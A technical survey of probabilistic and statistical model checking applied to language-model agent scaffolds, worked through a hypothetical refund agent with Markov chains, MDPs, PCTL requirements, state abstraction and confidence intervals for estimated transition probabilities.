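# Probabilistic and statistical model checking of language-model agent scaffolds

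## Agent scaffolds as Markov models

A language-model agent is a computer program that calls a language model in a loop. The program writes a prompt, sends it to the model, reads the answer, runs any tool the answer requests, such as a database query or a payment, and then either stops or repeats the loop. Probabilistic model checking uses a mathematical model of a whole system to compute how likely the system is to reach a given state, usually a bad one. Engineers have used it on wireless protocols, airbags and pacemakers. Statistical model checking estimates the same kind of probability by sampling runs. To apply either technique to an agent, one must first describe the agent as a Markov model, which is a finite set of states with probabilities of moving from one to the next.

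### The scaffold and what surrounds it

A scaffold, or harness, is the program around the model. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses both words for "every part of the agent that is fixed code rather than model output". This includes the system prompt (fixed text at the start of every request), the code that parses and routes the model's tool requests, and the code that extracts a final answer. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a taxonomy of 13 open-source coding agents, also includes the control loop and the strategy for managing the model's context. Scaffolds differ a good deal. Among those 13 agents, Aider gives the model no tools and leaves navigation to the user, while Moatless Tools has 37 action classes.

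Usage of "scaffold" varies. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for assembling an agent before the first prompt and "harness" for everything that happens afterwards. The run-time part matters most for verification, so this report uses "scaffold" broadly, to mean the ordinary program that builds prompts, parses outputs, runs tools and determines what happens next. A run is one complete execution of the agent.

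An agent's behavior in a run has three sources, which differ in how much we can know about them. One is the scaffold's code, which we can read. If the code sends every proposed payment to a check, that step has probability 1, and a model of the agent can represent it exactly.

A model call is one request to the language model together with its answer. The same prompt can produce different answers, and reading the scaffold doesn't reveal how often each one occurs. The practical way to find out is to make the call many times and count the answers.

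Users, tools and data also vary. A customer may write a clear message or a muddled one, and a database may hold a stale address. Logs sometimes show how frequently these things happen, but often no frequency is available, or the only one comes from last month's customers and there is no good reason to think next month's will resemble them.

### A refund agent

A hypothetical agent handles refund requests for a shop. In each round, the scaffold shows the customer's ticket to a language model, which proposes the right refund, proposes a wrong refund, or gives an answer that settles nothing. A second model call checks each proposal. It always passes a right refund and passes a wrong one with probability 0.10. The shop pays any refund that passes. Otherwise the agent tries again, with no limit on the number of rounds. A real check would sometimes reject a right refund, but assuming it never does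 keeps the arithmetic simple.

Tickets are either clear or ambiguous, and the model does worse on the ambiguous ones. The type of ticket the agent faces in a given round has no assigned probability.

| State | Ticket | to *try* | to *check* | to *right* | to *wrong* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *try* | clear | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0 |
| *try* | ambiguous | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0 |
| *check* | either | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

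The states *right* and *wrong* stand for a right and a wrong refund paid out. Both are final: once there, the run stays there.

Suppose the figures come from tests. In 500 calls on clear tickets, the shop's engineers got 10 wrong proposals, 300 right refunds and 190 retries. In 200 calls on ambiguous tickets, they got 40, 90 and 70 respectively. They then showed the check 50 wrong proposals, and it passed 5. Each probability in the table is one of these counts divided by the total for its test.

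### Markov chains, choices and schedulers

If every ticket is ambiguous, the agent is a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC), which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each to the next. Formally, it is a tuple $(S, s_0, P, L)$, where $S$ is the set of states, $s_0$ is the initial state (*try*, for the refund agent), and $P(s, s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. The probabilities out of each state sum to 1. $L$ labels states, for example as "wrong refund paid", so that requirements can refer to them. The probability of a sequence of states is the product of its transition probabilities. A run that goes from *try* to *check*, back to *try* and then to *right* has probability 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.45 = 0.081.

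Multiplying probabilities like this relies on the Markov assumption that the next step depends only on the current state, not on how the run got there. This is a strong assumption for the refund agent. By the third try, a real agent's prompt may well contain two failed attempts, and seeing them may make the model do better or worse, but a chain with a single *try* state gives the third attempt the same odds as the first.

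Restoring the two kinds of ticket makes the agent a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $(S, s_0, Act, P, L)$ with an additional set $Act$ of actions. In each step, one of the actions available in the current state $s$ is selected, with no probability attached to the selection. The next state is then drawn at random from $P(s, a, \cdot)$, the distribution for the selected action $a$. In the refund agent, only *try* offers a choice, between "clear" and "ambiguous", and every other state has a single action. An MDP with a single action in every state is a Markov chain, and *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines Markov chains this way.

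The standard reasons for leaving a choice without a probability apply fairly well to agents. In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues list components whose behaviour is unknown, parts of a system that are unknown or too complex to model in detail, and parallel processes whose steps may interleave in any order. The ticket belongs with the unknown components, and an agent that runs several tools at once would also have interleaved steps.

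In the refund agent's MDP, the model call is random and the customer's ticket is the choice. This reverses the usual setup in reinforcement learning, where the agent chooses and the environment is random. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) uses the reinforcement learning setup, as does *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), in which a language model chooses the actions. The 2025 paper's tool describes each state of a known MDP to the model in words, parses the answer into an action, builds only the part of the MDP that these actions can reach, and passes the result to Storm, a model checker. The guarantee is exact, and it concerns a task whose probabilities were given in advance. The mathematics is the same in both setups, so the sensible rule is to use a probability wherever there is evidence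 for one and a choice wherever there isn't.

A scheduler, also called an adversary, policy or strategy, is a function $\sigma$ that takes the run so far and returns one of the actions available in the current state. In the most general version, it may also choose at random. For example, "always ambiguous" and "ambiguous for the first two rounds, clear after that" are both schedulers. Fixing a scheduler resolves every choice of action, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain.

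The quantity of interest is nearly always a reachability probability, the probability that a run ever enters a given set of states $T$. For a Markov chain this is one number. For an MDP there is one number per scheduler, written $\Pr^\sigma(\mathrm{reach}\ T)$, and a safety analysis takes the largest:

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\max}(\mathrm{reach}\ T) = \sup_\sigma \Pr\nolimits^\sigma(\mathrm{reach}\ T)$$

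There are infinitely many schedulers, but Forejt and colleagues explain that some scheduler that uses neither memory nor randomness always attains the maximum probability, and there are only finitely many of those. The refund agent has two. Solving a few linear equations shows that the probability of ever paying a wrong refund is about 0.0033 if every round is clear and about 0.043, the worst case, if every round is ambiguous.

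This also explains why the example can let a ticket be ambiguous in one round and clear in the next, which seems strange (though a customer might add a message in between). Allowing this doesn't change the worst case, because no scheduler that switches produces a worse result than the one that keeps the ticket ambiguous throughout.

The 0.043 probability of a wrong refund is more than double the risk in any one round because the risk accumulates over repeated rounds. An ambiguous round ends in a wrong refund with probability 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 and leads to another round with probability 0.53. A reachability probability covers the whole run, whereas runtime monitoring, the most mature way of enforcing safety, gives guarantees only for single steps or short horizons, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026).

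### Writing requirements in PCTL

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a formal language for requirements such as "the agent pays a wrong refund with probability at most 0.01". It has two kinds of formula. State formulas are true or false in a state:

$$\varphi ::= \mathrm{true} \mid a \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi \wedge \varphi \mid P_{\bowtie p}[\psi]$$

Here $a$ is a label, $\bowtie$ is one of $<, \le, \ge, >$, and $p$ is a probability. Path formulas $\psi$ are true or false of a run. $X\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds in the next state, and $\varphi_1\,U\,\varphi_2$ means that $\varphi_2$ eventually holds and $\varphi_1$ holds until then. Adding a bound, as in $U^{\le k}$, requires $\varphi_2$ to hold within $k$ steps. The two abbreviations used most in practice are $F\varphi$, "eventually $\varphi$", which is short for $\mathrm{true}\,U\,\varphi$, and $G\varphi$, which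 means that $\varphi$ always holds.

The refund requirement is then $P_{\le 0.01}[F\,\mathit{wrong}]$. The operator $P$ combines a condition on runs with a threshold on its probability, and the resulting formula is either satisfied or not (Katoen, *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*). In an MDP, the threshold has to hold under every scheduler. The refund agent therefore fails the requirement at 0.01, since always-ambiguous tickets give a probability of 0.043, but it would meet the requirement at 0.05. Model checkers also accept the query $P_{\max=?}[F\,\mathit{wrong}]$, which has no threshold and returns the worst-case probability. This is generally more useful than knowing only that the requirement fails.

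Requirements about good outcomes instead set a minimum probability. *Verified Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Parker, 2025) gives examples for a mobile robot, including $P_{\ge 0.99}[G\,\neg\mathit{hazard}]$, "with probability at least 0.99 the robot never enters the hazard". Replacing *hazard* with *wrong* gives another form of the refund requirement.

### Why attach probabilities to a model call

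There is a case for modeling a language model without probabilities, as a component that may do anything. Ordinary model checking treats components that nobody understands this way. No test set covers every prompt, and frequencies measured over 200 calls are a poor guide to the 201st if a hostile customer wrote its prompt.

Applied to the refund agent, this caution makes the worst-case result uninformative. If the outcomes of both model calls are modeled as choices without probabilities, one scheduler has the first call propose a wrong refund and the check pass it, so the worst-case probability of a wrong refund is 1. This is correct, but it means only that a wrong refund is possible, which the engineers knew when they added the check. The result would be the same regardless of how good the model and the check are.

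If only one call is given probabilities, the worst-case probability of a wrong refund depends on which call it is. If the check passes wrong proposals with probability 0.10 but the first call remains arbitrary, the worst case is still 1, because the scheduler can propose wrong refunds every round until one passes. Capping the scaffold at three rounds would lower this to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. If the first call has its measured probabilities but the check is arbitrary, the worst case is about 0.31. The check then passes everything, so the result depends only on how often the first call proposes a right refund before a wrong one. With probabilities for both calls, the worst case falls to 0.043.

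In exchange, one gives up a guarantee that holds for any language model. Some facts about the refund agent hold for any model. For instance, no run reaches *wrong* without going through *check*, because the scaffold's code has no other route. Proving this requires knowing only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are, so it still holds with a new model version, a rewritten prompt or a malicious customer. The worst-case figure of 0.043 is not guaranteed to hold in any of these cases. If the check had passed 10 of the 50 wrong proposals instead of 5, the worst case would have been 0.082.

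The scheduler doesn't cover this gap. It varies only the choices in the model, here the kind of ticket, and leaves the probabilities within each kind fixed. A customer's message worded to mislead the language model is neither a clear nor an ambiguous ticket as the tests define them, so the figure of 0.20 doesn't apply to it. Parker cautions that all guarantees of this type depend on the accuracy of the probabilistic model, whose parameters often have to come from data.

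I think the field's rule, if it has one, is the engineers' rule of leaving the model call arbitrary for properties the code enforces by itself and using probabilities for the rest.

### Cheung's model of 1980

Researchers were computing a program's reliability from probabilities estimated for its parts long before language models existed. In *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model*, Cheung (1980) observed that software with known errors can still serve its users well if their requests don't touch the defective parts. Reliability therefore depends on how reliable each module is and how often users cause it to run. Cheung summarized usage in a user profile, measured as the probabilities with which control passes between modules.

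*How Different Architecture Based Software Reliability Models Are Related?* (Goševa-Popstojanova, Trivedi and Mathur, 2000) describes Cheung's Markov chain model of a program. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that module $i$ hands control to module $j$, and $R_i$ the probability that module $i$ produces a correct result. The chain has a state for each module, plus one for failure and one for correct output. It moves from $i$ to $j$ with probability $R_i\,p_{ij}$ and from $i$ to failure with probability $1 - R_i$. The program's reliability is the total probability of all paths from the entry module to correct output, including the infinitely many that go round loops, and it has a closed form. Cheung also used the chain to find which modules' reliability most affects the program's reliability, and so where testing effort should go.

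With modules replaced by model calls, this is close to the refund agent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) draws this connection, citing Cheung, and uses recorded agent runs to fit a Markov chain that ends in success or failure. In its motivating example, also a refund agent, a team has measured a pass rate of 0.72 on a benchmark and wants to know what effect a larger step budget or a fallback tool would have. The pass rate alone isn't enough to predict this. The paper tests the Markov assumption against the recorded runs before relying on the chain. This check matters more for an agent with a growing prompt than for modules that keep no state after handing over control.

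The main difference from Cheung is the treatment of users. His profile assigns them probabilities, so his result is an average over a known population. Suppose the shop trusted its logs and modeled 80% of tickets as clear. If the model drew the kind of ticket again in each round, the probability of a wrong refund would be about 0.0097, which meets the requirement of 0.01. If the ticket kept its kind for the whole run, the probability would be about 0.0112, which does not. The logs are the same in both cases, so the result depends on whether the model's states record the kind of ticket the agent is working on.

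## Choosing the states and the source of each transition

The refund agent has only four states because the example is simple. A real agent's full state includes the scaffold's variables, the contents of any files and databases its tools can reach, and the text of the next prompt, which usually grows with every round. Two runs almost never pass through the same full state, so if engineers counted how often one full state follows another, nearly every count would be 0 or 1.

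A state abstraction is a function that maps each full situation to one of finitely many model states. In the refund agent, it assigns the state *try* to every prompt that asks for a proposal, whether the prompt contains no failed attempts or ten. An abstraction has to separate situations that the requirement treats differently, so a right and a wrong payment can't share a state. Situations that do share a state should also have roughly the same transition probabilities, since the model gives them a single set, but this is much harder to ensure.

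### States from the control graph

The scaffold's code often suggests a finite set of states. Several agent frameworks (libraries for writing scaffolds) have the developer define the agent as steps with permitted transitions between them. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts this structure from four frameworks as a directed graph. In LangGraph, developers add nodes and edges by name, so the tool can read most of the graph directly. CrewAI has a list of tasks, whose order depends on whether the developer chose a sequential or a hierarchical process. AutoGen specifies which agent may speak after which. Google ADK nests agents inside sequential, parallel and loop agents, so the tool walks the tree and flattens it. The graph labels each node by kind (such as model call, tool, router or human) and each edge as direct, conditional, parallel or loop.

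The tool checks the graph without running the agent. If a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them, the tool finds the dead end and prints the path that leads there. Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes. It found structural defects in 5 and found that 10 had no human approval step. They wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included defects, so the results are evidence that the tool finds such defects but not of how common they are.

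The tool recovered every node and edge in 27 small test cases, though these used stand-ins for real framework objects. It identifies a human approval step in LangGraph only if the node's name contains the word "human", and otherwise labels the step a model call. This known weakness would matter in a Markov model, because tests of a language model provide no evidence of how often a human reviewer approves something.

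The extracted graph has no probabilities. Xavier and colleagues treat every conditional edge as possible, so their proofs hold whatever the language model outputs. This can cause false alarms, because a reported violation may follow a path that the router's conditions rule out. They haven't measured how often this happens. Engineers would have to attach a probability to each conditional edge to turn the graph into a Markov chain.

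Nodes also don't record the past. If a human must review every draft, the fact that the agent is at the *send* step doesn't show whether a review took place. The standard remedy is to pair each node with the state of a small automaton that tracks the rule, for example "no draft waiting" or "draft waiting for review". Xavier and colleagues do this for 15 rules, and their largest combined model had 24 states. The check found a missing review that ten random test runs of the same workflow had not revealed. The same pairing works for Markov chains and adds only the memory needed to track the rule.

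The control graph is too coarse to be useful for some agents. If the code is a single loop that calls the model and runs whatever tool the model requests, the graph has about two working nodes, and reading a file and deleting one share the same state. The states then have to be distinguished by the data that passes through the loop.

### States from predicates and clusters

One way to draw these distinctions is with predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the situation, such as "the refund exceeds $100". Each combination of truth values is a state. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses predicates taken from the safety rule, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household agent is in the kitchen. Someone who knows the domain has to write the predicates, and a danger nobody thought of won't show up in the states. The number of states also grows quickly,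 since ten predicates allow up to 1,024.

Clustering requires less foresight. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes each recorded step by features such as the type of tool and any error code, then groups similar steps into states. But steps with similar features may have different consequences. For example, an order lookup and an address lookup may both be grouped as successful database queries, even if the first usually leads to a payment and the second to another question for the customer.

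### States learned from runs

Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, choose predicates automatically according to how well they predict what the agent does next. Each time the agent calls a tool, their software records the call, its result and a snapshot of selected variables, such as a step counter or a flag for whether the tests passed. It then builds a decision tree over the snapshots. At each node of the tree it tries many predicates, such as "more than zero files written", and keeps the one with the highest information gain:

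$$IG(B, \pi) = H(A \mid B) - \sum_{b \in \{\mathrm{true},\, \mathrm{false}\}} \frac{|B_b|}{|B|}\, H(A \mid B_b)$$

Here $B$ is the set of snapshots at the node, and the predicate $\pi$ splits it into $B_{\mathrm{true}}$ and $B_{\mathrm{false}}$. $H$ is the entropy of the next tool call $A$, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the call is certain and 1 bit when it is equally likely to be either of two calls. Splitting stops when no predicate's gain exceeds a set threshold, and each leaf of the tree becomes a state.

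Koohestani and colleagues predict the next tool call because every log contains it and nobody has to label outcomes by hand. But the next call can be a poor guide to risk. In the refund agent, clear tickets lead to a proposal, and so to the check, in 62% of rounds, compared with 65% for ambiguous tickets. Splitting the tested calls by kind of ticket would add less than 0.001 bits of information about the agent's next step, so the tree would almost certainly merge the two kinds, even though the risk of a wrong refund is about 13 times as high for ambiguous tickets. The paper's appendix mentions other things to predict, including whether the run ends in a violation. Predicting violations would probably separate the two kinds of ticket, but someone would have to label the runs.

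The software next builds an MDP whose actions are the tools. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after tool $a$ is the fraction of recorded calls to $a$ in $s$ that led to $s'$. A transition that never occurred is missing from the model. Storm then computes $P_{\max=?}[F\,\mathit{success}]$ and $P_{\min=?}[F\,\mathit{failure}]$.

TriCEGAR is named after counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), an older technique from ordinary model checking. CEGAR starts with coarse states and, when a check fails, examines the path that caused the failure. If the real system could not follow that path, CEGAR splits the state responsible and checks again. Coarse states produce these false paths because they can join the beginning of one run to the end of another. TriCEGAR detects them by looking up the path in an index of recorded runs. If no run followed it, the states need splitting.

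This is risky because a path that no recorded run followed may be possible but rare, and rare bad paths are the main reason to do a safety analysis. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that the lookup guarantees nothing about unobserved runs. They also haven't implemented the refinement step, so the prototype uses only the initial tree.

Koohestani and colleagues tested the prototype on an agent that reads and writes files. They generated 1,000 ordinary runs with randomized file operations and 1,000 with injected anomalies, such as very long runs or unbalanced mixes of reads and writes. The prototype was meant to flag runs that were improbable under the MDP. It detected both kinds of anomaly but raised many false alarms about the mix of reads and writes, which they attribute to overly coarse states. They don't report detection or false-alarm rates. They also don't test whether the probabilities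 from Storm match how often the agent succeeds, which is the most important thing to know before relying on those probabilities.

The method still relies on expert judgment, because developers choose which variables to record. The prototype also has no predicates over free text, so a growing prompt affects the state only through summaries such as a step counter. *ATLAS* (2026) instead combines abstraction guided by a language model with algorithms that learn a probabilistic state machine from recorded runs. This might capture more of the text, but the grouping of situations into states then depends partly on a language model.

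### Single tokens as states

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses the finest abstraction proposed so far. It models the generation of a single answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each partial answer the language model might have written is a separate state, and each possible next token leads to a new state. The full chain would be far too large to build because a vocabulary contains thousands of tokens.

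Three bounds keep the model finite. The answer may have at most $L$ tokens. At each step, the tool takes tokens from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold $\alpha$, and it never takes more than $k$ of them. The remaining probability goes to a terminal state that stands for every omitted continuation. A separate function assigns each string a number, such as a sentiment score, so that PCTL requirements can refer to the text.

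For example, they asked how likely six language models were to continue "The player won because" with text that leans male or female. With $\alpha = 0.8$, $k = 15$ and $L = 5$, the chain for Mistral-7B had about 255,000 states and took around 13 hours to encode, build and check. The probability of text leaning male was 0.0365, against 0.0030 for female. They also gave two Gemma models the opening words of *Lolita* and checked whether the next five tokens closely matched the book. The probability of a close match was 0.33 for the 7B model and 0.06 for the 2B model.

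The tool reads the probability of every possible next token directly from the language model, so these results have no sampling error, but they do have error from the bounds. With $\alpha = 0.8$, up to 20% of the probability can drop out at each step, or more if the limit of $k$ tokens applies first. Over five steps, up to 67% can end up in terminal states even if that limit never applies. The figure of 0.0365 is therefore best read as a lower bound, and a result of zero means only that the explored part of the chain contains no such text. In one comparison over two tokens, raising $k$ from 9 to 32,000 increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637 and the computed probability from 0.004 to 0.005.

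This would be hard to apply to the refund agent, whose answers may run to hundreds of tokens. It could work where the prompt forces a one-word answer, such as "pass" or "fail" from the check, if the model's operator exposes the token probabilities. Even then, the result would be exact only for that prompt. Gross and colleagues found that replacing "player" with a near-synonym such as "athlete" or "contestant" considerably changed the probability of male-leaning text. A shop receives thousands of differently worded tickets, and token probabilities don't measure how often each wording arrives.

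### A probability or a free choice

After choosing the states, the modeler has to represent each source of variation as either a probability or a nondeterministic choice. This decision usually affects the result more than the method of finding states does, and published models differ widely on it.

| Model | Free choice | Source of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Xavier and colleagues | every conditional branch | none |
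| Wang and colleagues | none | counts from runs |
| *Measuring the Unmeasurable* | none | counts from runs |
| Koohestani and colleagues | which tool the agent calls | counts of what followed each call |
| Gross and colleagues | none | the language model's own output |
| Refund agent | kind of ticket | counts from tests |

Koohestani and colleagues do the reverse of the refund example. They leave the language model's decision free and assign probabilities to its consequences, because the deployed agent's habits in choosing tools are uncertain. This makes their two queries hard to use for safety. The maximum probability of success and the minimum probability of failure both assume that the agent chooses its tools as well as possible. If either query shows a high risk, no choice of tools would avoid it. But a low risk proves little, since an agent that nearly always picks the wrong tool could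 still have a minimum failure probability close to zero. A safety analysis would need the maximum failure probability instead, and with the tool choice left free, this could easily be close to 1.

If the engineers of the refund agent ignore the kind of ticket, they accidentally turn what should be a free choice into a probability and understate the worst case. Pooling all 700 tested calls gives 50 wrong proposals, 390 right refunds and 260 retries. The check passes a tenth of the wrong proposals, so out of 700 rounds, 5 would end in a wrong refund, 390 would end in a right one, and the rest would lead to another round. A run continues until it makes a refund, so the probability that it ends in a wrong one is 5/(5 + 390), or about 1.3%. With the kind of ticket as a free choice, the worst case comes from the ambiguous tickets alone and is 4/(4 + 90), or about 4.3%.

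The 1.3% depends on the test mix of 500 clear tickets and 200 ambiguous ones. If the engineers had tested 600 clear and 100 ambiguous, with the same success rates for each kind, the pooled figure would have been about 0.8%, and the same agent would have met the requirement of at most 1%. With 200 clear and 500 ambiguous, it would have been about 2.9%. A test set's mix often reflects what was easy to collect or what worried the engineers, so there is little reason to expect it to match the mix customers send. The worst case of 4.3% doesn't change with the mix, although testing fewer ambiguous tickets would make it less precise.

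The worst case matters even though no shop receives only ambiguous tickets, because a customer whose ticket stays ambiguous faces a 4.3% risk, and pooling averages this customer with people who face 0.3%. If the requirement concerns the total number of wrong refunds, an average is reasonable, but the mix of tickets should come from the shop's logs and appear in the model as an explicit step.

Pooling would be slightly wrong even if the test set matched the customers, because the pooled chain in effect redraws the kind of ticket every round. Ambiguous tickets tend to need more rounds, so their share of the unresolved tickets grows, while the pooled chain keeps it fixed. Drawing the kind once and recording it in the state gives about 1.5% instead of 1.3%.

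A scheduler can combine free choices in ways that never happen, which can make the worst case too pessimistic. If the kind of ticket, the state of the database and the length of the prompt are all free, the worst case combines the worst value of each, even if ambiguous tickets only ever arrive with short prompts. Where logs show that two conditions don't occur together, the model should leave out that combination.

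### Coarse and fine states

The pooled chain shows how coarse states hide differences. Splitting the states can reveal those differences, but it divides the same data among more states. One agent modeled in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* is a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The estimated probability of moving directly to success is 0.064 from its "tool call" state, with a 95% interval from 0.039 to 0.094. The estimate from its "wait" state is similar, at 0.057, but the interval is wider, from 0.007 to 0.153.

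Suppose the shop sells 15 categories of product and the engineers split both kinds of ticket by category, although the category makes no difference to the agent. Each category then has about 33 clear calls and 13 ambiguous ones. If the true rate of wrong proposals on clear tickets is 2%, the chance that 33 clear calls contain none is about 51%. In roughly half the categories, a model built directly from the counts would therefore give a wrong refund on a clear ticket a probability of zero.

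For the ambiguous tickets, the error goes in the other direction. Their true rate of wrong proposals is 20%, but with only 13 calls per category, there is a 79% chance that at least one category shows five or more. If the category is a free choice, the worst case comes from that category. With five wrong proposals, and the other eight calls divided between right refunds and retries in the usual proportion, the worst case rises from 4.3% to about 10% through sampling noise alone. The maximum of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, and more so with finer states.

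Koohestani and colleagues guard against this by requiring a minimum information gain for each split. They also suggest limiting the size of the tree and validating it on runs that were not used to build it. A simpler check is whether the two groups in a proposed split differ by more than chance would explain. The proposals were wrong for 2% of clear tickets and 20% of ambiguous ones, a gap of more than six standard errors, so the engineers should keep the two kinds separate. For a category with 13 ambiguous calls, the rate of wrong proposals has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so only a very large difference between categories would justify the split.

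## Estimating the probabilities of model calls

Once the engineers have chosen the states, they estimate the transition probabilities by counting. Suppose they observe $n_i$ moves out of state $i$, of which $n_{ij}$ lead to state $j$. The frequency estimate is

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}$$

Every probability in the refund agent's table is a frequency estimate. It converges on the true probability as the number of calls grows, but it can be far off when there are few calls or the outcome is rare. The model checker treats each estimate as exact, so it computes an exact answer for the estimated probabilities rather than the true ones.

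### Zero counts

Suppose the shop switches to a new language model, which makes no wrong proposals in 200 calls on ambiguous tickets. The frequency estimate of the probability of a wrong proposal is then 0, so the model of the scaffold has no transition from *try* to *check*, and the computed probability of a wrong refund is exactly 0. But if the true rate were 1%, 200 calls would still contain no wrong proposals about 13% of the time.

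Laplace smoothing avoids the zero by adding a constant $\alpha$, usually 1, to every count:

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij} + \alpha}{n_i + k_i\,\alpha}$$

Here $k_i$ is the number of states that can follow $i$. With three outcomes and $\alpha = 1$, the estimated probability of a wrong proposal is 1/203 (about 0.005), so *wrong* is reachable again. If the 200 answers were 120 right refunds and 80 retries, and the check still passes a tenth of wrong proposals, the probability of a wrong refund is about 0.0008.

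That number depends more on $\alpha$ than on the test results. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the same 200 calls would give a rate of 0.0005 for wrong proposals, a tenth as large. Smoothing can also overestimate a rate when there is little data. In the split by product category, with 33 clear calls per category and a true rate of 2%, the smoothed estimates would average about 4.6%.

The smoothing constant should go only to transitions that can occur. If the engineers smooth over all four states of the refund agent, *try* gets a direct transition to *wrong* with probability 1/204, although the scaffold's code allows no payment without a check. With the original counts for ambiguous tickets, this impossible transition raises the worst case from 4.3% to 5.3%, so the agent would fail a 5% limit that it otherwise meets.

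Wang and colleagues prevent this in PROBGUARD with a hand-written rule that lists the transitions the domain allows. For example, a car that has collided can't go on to reach its destination. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* instead smooths over every state and both final outcomes. This is understandable when the states are clusters, since no code defines which moves between clusters are possible. But in a model with ten such states, a state that the agent left 20 times gets an estimated probability of immediate failure of at least 1/32, even if the agent can't fail there.

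### Intervals for a single probability

Smoothing also produces a single number and doesn't show how far off it might be. The check passed 5 of 50 wrong proposals, and several methods can quantify the uncertainty in its true pass rate given those results.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest interval. For $n$ independent calls, the frequency estimate is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

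of the true probability, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For $n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.05$ this is 0.192, so the interval runs from 0 to 0.292. The half-width doesn't depend on the observed count. It has to allow for a true rate near one half, where counts vary most, and this makes it wasteful for rare outcomes, which are usually the ones that matter for safety.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. If $x$ of $n$ calls had the outcome, the limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ are the solutions of

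$$\sum_{k=x}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p_L^k (1-p_L)^{n-k} = \frac{\delta}{2}, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k} p_U^k (1-p_U)^{n-k} = \frac{\delta}{2}$$

$p_U$ is the pass rate at which the chance of five or fewer passes in 50 is 2.5%. Statisticians call the interval exact because it relies on no approximation. It covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually somewhat more often.

Bayesian estimation updates a prior distribution over the pass rate using the observed calls. With a uniform prior, $x$ passes in $n$ calls give the posterior distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(x+1,\ n-x+1)$. For the check, this is $\mathrm{Beta}(6, 46)$, whose mean, 6/52, is the same as the Laplace-smoothed estimate with $\alpha = 1$.

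| Method | 95% interval, 5 of 50 | Width | 95% interval, 0 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0 to 0.292 | 0.292 | 0 to 0.096 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.033 to 0.218 | 0.185 | 0 to 0.018 |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.044 to 0.214 | 0.170 | 0.0001 to 0.018 |

The Beta interval is narrowest because it relies on more assumptions. It contains the pass rate with 95% probability given the prior, while the other two methods' intervals are guaranteed to cover the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments, whatever that rate is. The last column shows that after 200 calls without a wrong proposal, the rate of wrong proposals is probably below about 2%, although Hoeffding's inequality only gives an upper bound of 9.6%.

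These widths have a large effect on the final answer. With the other probabilities held at their estimates, a check that passes 3.3% of wrong proposals gives a worst case of 1.5%, and one that passes 21.8% gives 8.8%. Interval models, covered in a later section, take ranges like these as input for every transition at once.

For a call with several outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution takes the place of the Beta distribution. A prior that gives each of $k$ outcomes the weight $\alpha$ leads to the posterior $\mathrm{Dirichlet}(n_{i1}+\alpha, \dots, n_{ik}+\alpha)$. For ambiguous tickets, with 40 wrong proposals, 90 right refunds and 70 retries, setting $\alpha = 1$ gives $\mathrm{Dirichlet}(41, 91, 71)$. The 95% credible interval for the rate of wrong proposals is then about 0.15 to 0.26. Each draw from the posterior is a set of three probabilities that sum to 1. An engineer can draw a thousand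 sets, solve the chain for each, and see how much the probability of a wrong refund varies.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* compares Dirichlet intervals with bootstrap intervals, which it computes by resampling whole runs with replacement and refitting the chain each time. For individual transitions, the two typically agree to within about 0.01. This agreement is reassuring about the choice of method, but both methods use the same recorded runs, so unrepresentative runs would bias both equally.

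### Making several intervals hold together

The refund agent has seven estimated probabilities: three for clear tickets, three for ambiguous ones, and the check's pass rate. The union bound limits the probability that at least one of several events occurs to the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are correlated. If each estimate has a 95% interval, the probability that at least one interval misses the true value could be as high as 35%. The engineers therefore give each interval $\delta = 0.05/7$, or about 0.007, so that all seven hold together with probability at least 0.95.

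At this level, the check's Clopper–Pearson interval widens from 0.033–0.218 to 0.021–0.266. The number of calls needed per state grows slowly as models get larger, because under Hoeffding's inequality it depends on the logarithm of the number of intervals. For a thousand intervals, each state needs about 2.9 times as many calls as for a single interval. Reaching every state often enough is usually the greater burden.

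### How errors grow along a run

A small error in a transition probability can cause a large error in the result. Suppose a loop is estimated to exit to *wrong* with probability 0.0005 and to *right* with probability 0.0005, and otherwise repeats. The estimated probability that a run ends wrong is then 0.0005/(0.0005 + 0.0005), or one half. If the true values are 0.0006 and 0.0004, each estimate is off by only 0.0001, but the probability of ending wrong is 0.6. The loop lasts a thousand steps on average, and the error can affect the result at each step. Estimating the 0.0005 to within 0.0001 with 95% confidence would take about 190,000 calls.

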